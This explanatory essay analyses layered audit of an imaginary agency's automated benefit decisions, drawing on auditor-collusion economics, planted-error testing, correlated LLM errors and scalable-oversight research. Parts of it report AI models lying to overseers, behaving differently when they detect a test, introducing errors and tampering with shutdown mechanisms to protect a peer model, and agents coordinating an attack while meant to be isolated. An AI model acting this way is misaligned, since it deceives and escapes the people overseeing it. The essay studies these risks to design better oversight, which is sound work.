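A2 can't reopen every file for every report, so the agency has to decide what a summary should contain and when to check the underlying files. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) divides the risk of error in a decision based on reports into the part that would remain even if the reader used the reports perfectly and the part added by using them badly. Thinking harder about the same reports can reduce the second part, but only new information from the source can reduce the first. An extra auditing system that reads A1's summary more carefully might therefore catch a contradiction in it, but could not discover a problem that the summary omits.

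Reports of equal length and accuracy can also be easier or harder to follow up. Ao and colleagues give the example of a service centre that can handle eleven of its twelve appointments and needs an outside provider for one. A specialist could report whether a particular provider is available, which sometimes settles the matter immediately, or whether any provider is available for a particular appointment. In the second case, the coordinator would then know whether that appointment's record is worth opening. In the agency, A1 could report that 3% of refusals involve a disputed address, or it could list the refusals in which the register was the only evidence of where the claimant lived. The list would probably be more useful to H, because an officer could telephone those claimants.

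*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a formula much like Williamson's. If each step of a chain preserves a fraction γ of a signal, *L* steps preserve γ^*L*^ of it, so a chain that only relays information always weakens it. Intermediate steps are useful if they add evidence of their own, as A2 would if it checked addresses against the tax office's records. Rereading the national register wouldn't be enough, because Ao and colleagues assume accurate sources and the woman's entry is out of date.

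How the systems hand over their work also matters. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) found that chains of specialised models did worse than one competent model when their roles and checks were unclear, and that structured, traceable handovers improved accuracy. Most failures that a chain couldn't recover from began with a bad plan in the first step. If the same held for audits, a mistake in how A1 defined an "error" would do more harm than anything lost between A2 and H.

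### A system's account of its own reasoning

A1's report may include its explanation for approving a refusal. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another system can check that text for problems. The text is useful evidence only if it reflects what produced the answer. Nothing guarantees this, because the explanation is also output from the model under review. A1 might approve the woman's refusal because her file resembles thousands of earlier refusals, and then write that it had verified her address. In the experiment that Danielsson and Uthemann cite, the trading model that lied to its overseers gave them a plainly false account.

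More capable models won't necessarily explain their work better. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become less monitorable, meaning overseers could learn less from reading it. An agency that moved A1 to a more capable model might therefore get less informative explanations of its checks, even if the checks themselves became more accurate.

A2 may be able to do without A1's explanation in many cases. In Liu's experiment, the full record contained the screens and actions from earlier lives but none of the agents' reasoning. New agents that received this record did about as well as the agent that had kept its own words. They had to learn the rules of a game, which is easier than judging another system's conduct, but the result suggests giving A2 a log of which databases A1 queried, which fields it compared and which decisions it changed.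 If the log showed that A1 had consulted only the register, A2 could see that a claim to have verified the address independently was false. Software outside A1's control would have to write the log, because otherwise A2 would still be relying on A1's account of itself.

A log of actions doesn't show why A1 gave one fact more weight than another. A2 could investigate that by giving A1 pairs of files that differ in only one fact, as an auditor could do to test the loan program of the Etzionis' imaginary bank.

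## Whether the auditing systems are independent of what they audit

A1's log and pairs of test files give A2 good evidence about A1, but H benefits only if A2 can detect A1's mistakes and the people who run A2 want to report them. The company that operates A2 may earn more from a clean report than from an honest one. Even if the company is honest, A2 may make the same mistakes as A1. These failures of independence need different remedies. Changing how the agency pays the company won't help A2 detect mistakes it shares with A1, and a system that works quite differently from A1 can still belong to a firm that wants to keep its contract.

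### What an auditor's silence is worth

The economist Jean Tirole set out the standard model of an auditor with something to gain. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, published 1986), he argued that coalitions inside an organisation can greatly affect its efficiency. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) explains how the model works.

A principal owns an enterprise, an agent does the work, and a supervisor observes the agent. Conditions for production are either good or bad, and the agent knows which. When conditions are good, the agent could slack off and blame bad conditions for the low output, so the principal has to pay a bonus to make hard work worthwhile. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the conditions. If the principal has proof that conditions are good, it can demand high output without paying the bonus.

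The agent therefore has a reason to pay the supervisor to hide the proof, and a supervisor on a fixed salary loses nothing by agreeing. (In this model the supervisor can suppress evidence by claiming to have found nothing, but can't invent it.) An agent who would lose *b* if the proof came out would pay up to *b* to keep it hidden. To get honest reports, the principal must therefore offer the supervisor a reward *r* ≥ *b* for reporting the proof.

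Suppose D's builder earns a $100,000 bonus in any month when A1 finds fewer than 3,000 errors, and another firm operates A1 for a flat fee. In a month when A1 finds 4,000, the builder would pay the operator up to $100,000 to report 2,900. To prevent this, the agency could offer the operator $100,000 for proof that D had missed its target. A $20,000 reward would be enough if the agency cut the builder's bonus to $20,000, but the builder would then have less reason to improve D. The principal in Tirole's model combines the two measures, offering a reward and reducing the bonus.

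Rewards for reporting also make the supervisor's income depend on luck, because the proof isn't always there to find. A supervisor who dislikes risk wants extra pay for this. One who can't bear any risk can't be given a reward, and the principal has to give up the agent's bonus. Mookherjee notes that hiring such a supervisor may still be worthwhile, because the supervisor will always hand over evidence that helps the agent. In the benefits agency, an operator in league with D's builder would still defend D against unfair blame, but H would receive only the evidence that favored D.

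The agent can also pay the supervisor before there is anything to hide. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extend Tirole's model to deals in which the supervisor agrees to stop looking. They show that the principal can sometimes ignore this danger, depending on how readily supervision produces information. A1 can check a file in a second, so its operator saves little by not running it. But the operator could do D's builder a favour by leaving addresses out of the check, and A1's reports would then all be true but omit the register.

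A $100,000 bribe would go to the people who configure A1, since A1 itself has no use for the money. They could suppress a whole class of findings by changing one setting. Suppressing the same findings in a large office of human auditors would require far more people to keep quiet.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' interests comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An audit firm visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sends its report to the plant and the regulator.

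Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The state's High Court had added safeguards, such as barring auditors from working for the same plant more than three years in a row and threatening to revoke the licences of those who filed false reports, but these achieved little. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

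The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
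- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges recheck some plants audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For particulate matter in chimney smoke, auditors had reported 7% of those plants above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. Auditors also seem to have reported such readings for plants that were much cleaner, perhaps because making up a reading is less work than taking one, so some of the false reports probably weren't meant to protect a client.

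Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut such reports by about 80%, but too many readings still clustered below the limit.

Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. Differences in skill or honesty between firms can't explain that gap, so it is the study's strongest evidence that the old arrangement, rather than a shortage of competent auditors, produced the false reports.

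Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, for whom the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. It had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the plants in the year before the study. Honest reports might have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had not acted on them.

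Duflo and colleagues introduced the rules as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy-linked pay began, which suggests that the pay had a separate effect, though this comparison wasn't randomised. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the rules depend on one another. If a plant can choose its auditor, back-checks give only weak incentives, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the work, and a higher fee without back-checks still allows side payments.

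The imaginary agency resembles Gujarat before the experiment. H bought D, H chooses the firm that runs A1, and a report that finds many errors in D makes H look bad. A national audit office could instead choose that firm at random from an approved list, pay it from a common fund and re-check some of its work. Re-checking 20% of the decisions would take officers about 3,300 hours a month, so the office would probably settle for a much smaller sample. The supply of auditors may be the hardest part to copy, because Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and an agency might find only two or three companies able to audit D.

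### Testing the auditor with planted errors

Back-checks require somebody to repeat the auditor's work. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) describes a way to avoid this. Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to compare the till with the bills each night. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he says, he has no reason to lie but no reason to count either. In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others only if he doesn't. Bob now has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage.

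Many organisations already do something similar. US airport security superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' X-ray screens. Police departments have left wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. Companies that pay online workers to judge the quality of images include some images whose quality they already know.

Paying the same amount for every correct verdict gives an operator little reason to check files when errors are rare. If 95% of the test files given to A1's operator are right and 5% are wrong, the operator could pass them all unread and collect 95% of the money. In Rahman's main example, the payment for a correct answer rises as that answer becomes rarer. If a share μ of the files is right, the operator earns 1/μ for passing a right file and 1/(1 − μ) for flagging a wrong one, or about 1.05 and 20 here. Passing every file then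 earns an average of 0.95 × 1.05, or about 1 per file, and flagging every file earns 0.05 × 20, which is also 1. Checking every file correctly earns an average of 2, so checking is worthwhile if it costs the operator less than 1 per file.

A1 doesn't need an incentive to check files carefully, but its operator might run a cheaper model than the contract specifies or skip files, and planted errors would reveal both. Planted errors would also let H test A2 separately from A1. If H's staff insert wrong decisions before A1's review, only the ones A1 misses will reach A2. The staff should therefore insert some after A1's review, half of them with a note that A1 had approved the file. If A2 caught 80% of the errors without the note and 50% of those with it, A2 would be deferring to A1. Some of the planted files should be sound decisions that look suspicious, since otherwise A2 could score well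 by flagging every file. The staff must remove every planted file before it affects a real claimant.

The scheme depends on secrecy, and Rahman admits that it breaks down if the person under observation tells the monitor what to expect. The planter may be unreliable too, because H would like A1 to look good and could plant only the kinds of error that A1 always catches. An outside body should therefore choose the files.

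Software may also detect that a file is a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. If a model checked suspected tests more carefully than ordinary files, its detection rate on tests would overstate how well it detected errors in the rest of its work. The safest planted error is probably a real wrong decision from a past month, with the names and dates changed.

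### When each auditor can buy off the next

Planted errors help when someone trustworthy plants them. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) models a chain in which nobody is trustworthy. One monitor investigates a possible crime, the next investigates whether the first had proof for its accusation, and so on. Investigating takes effort and doesn't always succeed. A monitor who discovers that the previous one lied can report the lie for a reward or accept a payment to keep quiet.

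To prevent such deals, the reward for reporting must at least equal the penalty the guilty neighbour would suffer plus the expected cost of being falsely accused by the next monitor. This is Tirole's condition with an extra term. But a large reward tempts a monitor to make accusations without investigating. Only a large penalty for unfounded accusations deters that, and a monitor facing a large penalty will pay more for its neighbour's silence, so the next reward must be larger still. Strulovici proves that rewards have to grow without limit along the chain, and that if they can't, no monitor investigates truthfully.

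The result assumes that the monitors have no ethical motives and that any two neighbours can strike a deal. In the model, a monitor who doesn't investigate truthfully removes the reason for the one below to do so, and the failure spreads down the chain. If we drop the first assumption, an honest person at the top who does check would stop this, much as Hurwicz expected of his rare honest "intervenors". For the agency, everything would then depend on H being honest and having time to check.

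The operators of A1 and A2 could negotiate bribes, even though the systems themselves don't. If one company operates both, it doesn't need a deal, because the same managers decide what each system reports. Mookherjee describes later models in which an external auditor cross-checks an internal auditor who may be colluding with the workers. Two operators with separate owners, contracts and customers would give the agency some of the protection that such a cross-check provides.

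### Redundancy and its limits

Even if the operators are separate and honest, H needs A2 to catch what A1 misses. The case for expecting this goes back to the American political scientist Martin Landau, whose *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) criticised reformers who treated any overlap between government offices as waste. Engineers duplicate important parts, such as a car's braking circuits, because a system can then be more reliable than any of its components. If two brake circuits each fail once in 1,000 journeys, independently of each other, both fail together once in a million. Landau thought that overlapping offices, courts and legislative chambers could protect government in a similar way. The first calculation for the benefits agency, in which two auditing systems reduced 5,000 errors to 200, relied on the same reasoning.

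Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied accidents with nuclear weapons, doubted that organisations get the full benefit of redundancy. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he considered proposals to protect nuclear sites by adding guards. One objection was that a backup can introduce a new way to fail, since every extra guard is another insider who might help a thief. A1 creates a similar risk if it can reverse D's decisions, because a faulty update to A1 could cancel thousands of correct payments overnight.

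Sagan also argued that people work less carefully when they know somebody else is checking, and that organisations use added safety as a reason to take more risks. Adding A2 doesn't itself change how A1 runs, but A1's developers might accept a lower detection rate because A2 will follow, and H might let D decide harder cases because two systems will review them. If the harder cases raised D's error rate from 5% to 15%, 600 errors would get past both auditing systems, even if those systems failed independently.

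An auditing system may not fail independently of the system it audits. The booster joint that failed on the space shuttle Challenger had a second rubber seal as a backup, but the cold stiffened both. Two pieces of software can also share a weakness, even when different people write them. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification. Most versions were very reliable. Yet in a million tests, two or more versions failed on the same input far more often than independent failures would explain, because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

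### What correlated misses do to the error count

A short formula gives the effect on an audit chain. Suppose that each of two auditing systems misses a share *p* of the errors, and that their misses have correlation ρ (rho), which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if both systems always miss the same errors. The share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

The first term is the rate at which both systems would miss the same error if they were independent. The second is the covariance of their misses, which equals the correlation multiplied by p(1 − p), the variance of a single system's misses.

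At the agency, *p* is 0.2. With ρ = 0, both systems miss 4% of the 5,000 errors, or 200. With ρ = 0.5, they both miss a share of 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 600 errors. A2 would still catch 80% of all errors if it worked alone, but it catches only 40% of those A1 misses, which are the only ones the agency needs it to catch. With ρ = 1, A2 catches none of the 1,000 errors that A1 misses.

The correlation can also be negative. If A2's designers built it specifically to find what A1 overlooks, the two systems might never miss the same error, so no errors would remain. With *p* = 0.2, this corresponds to ρ = −0.25.

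H can't see the correlation by looking at how well the two systems agree. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. H could use the same method if A2 checked all 100,000 decisions without seeing A1's verdicts. The estimated total is the number of errors A1 found, times the number A2 found, divided by the number both found. With independent systems, that gives 4,000 × 4,000 ÷ 3,200 = 5,000, which is right. Correlated misses make it too low:

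| Correlation of misses | Errors both find | Errors actually left | Errors H would think were left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,200 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.25 | 3,400 | 400 | 106 |
| 0.5 | 3,600 | 600 | 44 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

As the systems become more alike, more errors remain, yet H sees more reason to feel confident. Testers can correct this misplaced confidence by planting errors and counting how many both systems miss. If A1 and A2 each miss 100 of 500 planted errors, and their misses are independent, they should both miss about 20. If they both miss 60, the correlation between their misses is 0.5. As with A1's detection rate, this figure applies only to errors like those the testers thought of planting.

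### How similar language models' mistakes are

If A1 and A2 are language models, the agency might hope to keep the correlation low by buying them from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this idea on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two public collections of test results and a CV-screening task. In one collection, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

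Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company or with the same architecture. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different companies and architectures. An agency that bought the two best models on the market, made by different companies, might therefore get less independence than it expected.

The 60% can't be used as ρ in the formula because it measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas ρ depends on how often one model is wrong when the other is. The distinction has some practical value, because an officer may notice the conflicting explanations when A1 and A2 misjudge a file in different ways, but nothing will look odd if they make the same mistake for the same reason.

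Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Two models that are each right 95% of the time will agree on most questions because they are right, so the paper introduces a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The measure also accounts for the probabilities each model assigned to the possible answers. By this measure, too, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Models that judged other models' answers gave higher scores to those that resembled them.

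They also studied training a stronger model on labels from a weaker one. The stronger model gained more when the two had different knowledge. This supports choosing an A2 that knows different things from A1, even if A2 is somewhat less capable overall.

In a later study, *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that different companies' models often gave strikingly similar replies to open-ended requests, which have no single right answer. This makes it harder to dismiss the earlier results as a quirk of multiple-choice tests, although it isn't evidence about errors.

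Better models can still be worth buying even if their misses are more correlated. Suppose the agency has two systems that each miss 20% of errors, and their misses have a correlation of 0.3. It replaces them with two that each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.6. The number of errors that both systems miss falls from 440 to 320, but H would wrongly expect 50 if H assumed the new systems were independent.

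None of these experiments involved benefit files, and the models may not be the main source of correlated errors in the agency. Two otherwise unrelated models will still miss the same errors if both rely on the national register, so giving A2 a second source of data could make it more independent than buying it from a second company would.

### Models that favour or protect other models

Goel and colleagues' finding about judges is partly a case of Tirole's problem, because a judge that scores its own kind more generously behaves as though it had an interest in the result. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that language models, without any payment or instruction to do so, rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing more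 reliably, the preference grew stronger.

Independence matters when companies measure themselves with their own products. In September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its Claude models lead, and acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings. The ratings may be accurate, but no one can tell until other developers' models or outside researchers rate the same work.

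Some models do more than score generously. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) gave models from several companies tasks that, if done properly, would lead to another model being shut down. Some models introduced errors into their work to prevent the shutdown, and some tampered with the shutdown mechanism. The researchers constructed these scenarios, and the results don't establish why the models acted this way or how often they would do so in ordinary work. The behavior is still a risk for an agency, whatever the motive. If A2 learns that the agency will replace A1 for making too many errors, A2 has the kind of information that models in the experiment had when they gave false reports.

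A real incident suggests that agents can also join in with what other agents are doing. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages during a test and joined an attack on another company's systems. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other. They weren't auditors, and an auditing system might not have taken part, but the incident is a reason to let A1 and A2 communicate only through the files and reports that H can read.

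The agency can reduce favouritism by hiding from A2 both A1's identity and what depends on the result. That may not be enough if A2 recognises A1's style. The agency can check for favouritism more directly by having A2 review the same set of verdicts several times, labelled as the work of A1, of a rival company's system or of a human officer. The verdicts are identical, so if A2 finds fewer faults under one label, the label must be the cause. To test whether A2 recognises A1's style, the agency could have another program rewrite A1's explanations in a standard form and see whether A2 then finds more faults.

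## Whether more levels of review catch more errors

In tests of layered review by language models, the first review usually helps, the second helps less, and further ones can add almost nothing or make the results worse. In the first calculation for the benefits agency, by contrast, every extra level reduces errors. If A1 and A2 come from different companies, use different data and have no reason to protect each other, A2 cuts the remaining errors from 1,000 to 200, and a third level would leave 40.

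### A medical hierarchy built from language models

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built a system (TAO) that imitates the way a nurse refers a hard case to a physician and a physician refers it to a specialist. Language models play all the roles. A case goes through these steps:

1. A recruiter reads the case and lists the kinds of expertise it needs, such as a pharmacist or an ethicist.
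2. A router assigns each expert to one of three tiers. Tier 1 screens for obvious risks, tier 2 reviews the case in depth and tier 3 settles the hardest ones. The tiers hold at most three, two and one agents.
3. Starting with the lowest tier, each agent rates the risk as low, medium, high or critical, and its own confidence from 0 to 1. It also explains its reasoning and recommends whether to escalate. Agents in the same tier can discuss the case.
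4. If any agent recommends escalation, or the tier as a whole does, the tier offers the case to the one above. The higher tier can refuse it and send it back with feedback.
5. A final decision agent reads all the opinions and summaries of the discussions, then sets a risk level and makes a recommendation.

The agency's A2 re-checks everything A1 passed, whereas TAO's upper tiers check only what a lower tier sends them. TAO's approach saves work, but a danger that every tier 1 agent misses may never reach tier 2. However, the final agent receives tier 1's opinions directly, so it can still consider a finding that tier 2 leaves out.

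The right to refuse is riskier. Tier 2 accepted 85% of the cases that tier 1 offered it, and tier 3 accepted 70% of those from tier 2. These rates don't show how many refusals were mistakes. If A2 had the same right, it could turn back A1's concern about the register, and H would hear of it only if the agency also sent H a list of refusals. Requiring a reviewer to give evidence before it overrules another system may help, but the results are mixed. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026), such a rule raised the share of best possible answers by 6.3 percentage points for one small model and lowered it by 2.1 points for another, compared with letting them overrule freely.

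### How well the hierarchy did

Kim and colleagues compared TAO with ten other methods, including single models, groups of models that voted or debated, and other medical multi-agent systems. They report that TAO did best on four of five healthcare safety benchmarks (standard sets of test cases), by up to 8.2 percentage points. The largest gain was on medical prompts written to provoke bad answers. Using Gemini 2.0 Flash, TAO responded appropriately to 58.3% of them, against 50.1% for the next-best method.

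Most gains were smaller. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, TAO scored 92.0% on a multiple-choice safety test and the runner-up scored 91.3%, each with an error margin of about two points. The paper has no significance tests. One benchmark is hard to interpret because Kim and colleagues describe lower scores as safer but count higher scores as better in their results.

On the same benchmark, removing tier 1 from TAO hurt performance the most and removing tier 3 hurt it the least. But tier 1 had three agents and tier 3 had one, so part of the difference may only reflect the number of agents removed. A second experiment also suggested that the lowest tier matters most. TAO did almost as well with its strongest models at the bottom and weaker ones above as it did with the strongest models everywhere, while the opposite order did worse. This makes sense in a system where tier 1 decides what the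 other tiers see. An agency that could afford only one excellent model might do better to use it for A1 than for A2.

On a benchmark for medical triage (deciding whom to treat first), TAO's accuracy rose from about 57% with one agent to 68.6% with six, then fell slightly with more. A simple majority vote levelled off at about 63% after three or four agents. TAO's figures are for the best arrangement at each team size, which probably exaggerates the benefit of adding agents, since there are more ways to arrange six agents than two. On a sample triage case, TAO cost 21 times as much as a single model, though still less than a third of a cent, and took 23 seconds instead of two.

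Kim and colleagues also asked six doctors to decide 20 triage cases themselves and then comment on how TAO had handled them. TAO chose the right answer in 8 cases (40%) alone and in 12 (60%) with the doctors' feedback. The doctors averaged 51.8% on their own. The feedback corrected four answers and spoiled none, which is encouraging but weak evidence. If feedback were as likely to spoil an answer as to correct it, all four changes would still be improvements one time in 16. The doctors agreed moderately well on whether a case had needed human oversight, but not at all on how confident to be that TAO had dealt with the safety risks.

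Even much better scores would show little about accountability. The triage benchmark marks an answer as right if it matches the value, such as fairness, that somebody assigned to the question. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, judged the replies to the provocative prompts, and newer Gemini models wrote some of those replies. TAO records each opinion and escalation, and a hospital could use that record as evidence. But the tests included no patients who could question the final agent's decisions, and nobody had to answer for the wrong ones.

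### What a second and third review add

Researchers have run simpler tests of repeated review on newer models, mostly with code. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of checking the work of seven coding models. One benchmark had 31 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Adding a separate critic that reported faults for the first model to repair raised the share of tasks solved by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on average and raised costs by 13% to 25%. Telling a model to recheck its own finished work raised the share by 0.7 to 6.0 points. The versions that rejected the work and told the model to continue cost 60% to 76% more than no check.

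The benefit of further reviews faded quickly. The models solved 56.8% of the tasks without a critic. One round of review raised that to 62.7%, a second raised it to 65.6%, and two more raised it to only 66.1%.

Repeated review can also do harm. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 documents, scripts and pieces of code that each contained five planted errors. On average, one review found 2.6 of the five errors and raised 5.2 false alarms. Adding a second review by a fresh copy of the model brought the totals to 3.1 errors and 9.7 false alarms. Letting the reviewer question the author first made little difference. Song thinks a reviewer told to find errors invents them once it has found the obvious ones. Some of the false alarms may have been real errors that nobody had planted, but probably not enough to reverse the result.

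The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Song counted every mistaken objection against the reviewer. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a mistaken objection did limited damage because the critic could run the program and show that it failed, and the first model could repeat the test before changing anything.

False alarms also change the agency's arithmetic, which so far has assumed that there are none. Suppose that each auditing system still catches 80% of the errors that reach it but also flags 1% of the correct decisions, and that the agency reverses every decision they flag. (Figures are rounded to the nearest ten.)

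| Level added | Errors corrected | Correct decisions reversed | Wrong decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| A1 | 4,000 | 950 | 1,950 |
| A2 | 800 | 940 | 2,090 |
| A3 | 160 | 930 | 2,860 |

One level is now the best number. A1 more than halves the wrong decisions, but A2 creates more errors than it corrects, and A3 is worse still. In general, a level reduces the number of wrong decisions only if

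c × e > f × (1 − e),

where *e* is the share of wrong decisions among those that reach it, *c* is the share of these that it catches, and *f* is the share of correct decisions that it flags by mistake. A2 would need a false-alarm rate below about 0.85% to be worth having, and A3 would need one below about 0.17%. The better the lower levels do, the harder it is for the next level to meet the condition.

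Such low rates may be hard to achieve. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) reports a pilot study on 100 problems in which a model reviewing its own answers detected 85% of its errors but also rejected 35% of its correct answers. A reviewer from a different model family rejected only 2% of the correct answers, but even that rate would be too high for A2.

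The agency can avoid this problem by having an officer examine each flag before reversing a decision. A3 would produce about 1,100 flags, and at ten minutes each an officer would need about 180 hours to find the 160 real errors among them. That is one error roughly every 70 minutes, compared with one every 79 hours if the officer read random files that A1 and A2 had passed. So a third auditing system that would do harm if it decided cases could still be useful for choosing which files a person reads.

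### Where to put a check

The position of a check can matter more than the number of levels. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes an experiment on chains of models that wrote financial analyses, in which each model received only the previous model's text. Without any check, 60.7% of errors remained at the end. A single check at the end reduced this only to 58.4%, because by then the text no longer contained the information needed to test the original claim. Checking at every handover reduced it to 16.2%, but this also meant more checks, so position doesn't explain the whole difference.

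A level of review can add errors even if it makes no new judgements. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026) calculated the error rate when nine reviewers vote on a case and each is independently wrong 20% of the time. The majority is wrong in 1.96% of cases. If three team leaders each collect three votes and report only which side won, the majority of the leaders is wrong in 3.02%. The leaders' reports omit how close each vote was, so two teams that split 2–1 can outvote a third that was unanimous on the other side, even though five of the nine reviewers sided with the third team. If the leaders report the vote counts, the error rate returns to 1.96%.

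Krishnamaneni and Kurni also worked out which verdicts to check again. Checking the close votes is the best policy if reviewers' mistakes are mostly independent, but it can do worse than checking at random if reviewers share faulty evidence. Suppose that in 10% of cases a shared piece of faulty evidence makes each reviewer wrong 90% of the time. Then 24% of the unanimous verdicts are wrong. Starting with the close votes leaves an overall error rate of 9.98%, compared with 9.41% from checking the same number of cases at random. Choosing the checks by their expected benefit, which here means starting with the unanimous verdicts, leaves 6.73%.

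These calculations use imaginary voters, but they show a weakness in escalating cases based on doubt or disagreement. If three agents in A1 all consulted the national register, they would agree that the woman whom D refused still lived at her old address and see no reason to escalate her case. The agency should therefore also escalate some unanimous verdicts, especially those that rest on a single source.

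### Weaker systems that oversee stronger ones

An extra level may help bridge a gap in expertise, rather than catch what the last level missed. H knows less than A2 about the law and statistics behind D's decisions, which is the tension Bendor and Swistak describe between specialists and their reviewers. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied whether a chain of systems could bridge such a gap. A weak but trusted system would oversee one slightly stronger than itself. If that worked, people could trust the second system to oversee a third, and so on up to a system that the first could not oversee directly.

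Engels and colleagues treat each step as a contest and rate the contestants with Elo scores, which chess organisations use to rank players. If the overseer has rating *G* and the system under oversight has rating *H* (here a number, not the head of the agency), the overseer succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. An overseer rated 400 points above the system it oversees succeeds 91% of the time, and one rated 400 points below succeeds 9% of the time. Nested oversight works only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. One failure is enough to break the chain, because an untrustworthy system then becomes the next overseer. In the agency's first calculation, by contrast, an error survived only if every level missed it.

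The model distinguishes a system's general ability from its skill at a particular oversight task. Suppose the strongest system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, but its skill at resisting oversight only equals the first overseer's skill at overseeing. Suppose also that both skills rise by one point for each point of general ability. An overseer then has a 400-point advantage over a system of the same general ability. If *n* equal steps bridge the gap in general ability, the overseer's advantage at each step is 400 − 400/*n*.

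| Steps | Overseer's advantage at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 267 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 300 | 85% | 52% |

Two steps are best. Smaller steps are easier, but each extra step is another chance to fail, and no step can succeed more than 91% of the time because the overseer's advantage can't exceed 400 points. If the task didn't favour overseers at all, so that the domain gap was also 400 points, one step would succeed 9% of the time and two only 6%. Splitting the job into steps therefore helps only when overseers already have some advantage.

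Engels and colleagues measured that advantage in practice by having language models play four games. In the first, a judge read a debate between two models and tried to choose the correct side. In the second, a group tried to identify a hidden opponent through discussion. In the third, one model inserted a hidden fault into a computer program and another inspected the code. In the fourth, a role-play, a monitor tried to keep control of a fictional company's AI. From the results, they estimated the chance of success at a general gap of 400, using the best number of steps for each game. It was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the discussion game, 10.0% for the code and 9.4% for the role-play. Even the debate figure is poor, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

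The best number of steps also depended on the game. In three games, overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did, so longer chains became better as the gap grew. In the code game, the opponents gained more. Two steps were best there over a middle range of gaps, and one step was best beyond it.

These percentages aren't forecasts for current systems. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, and their general ratings spanned only 274 points, so an estimate for a gap of 400 extends the trend well beyond the data. Engels and colleagues also tested single steps and multiplied the results, but failures in a real chain could depend on one another. Whatever the exact numbers, a chain can be too long whenever each step has some fixed minimum risk of failure.

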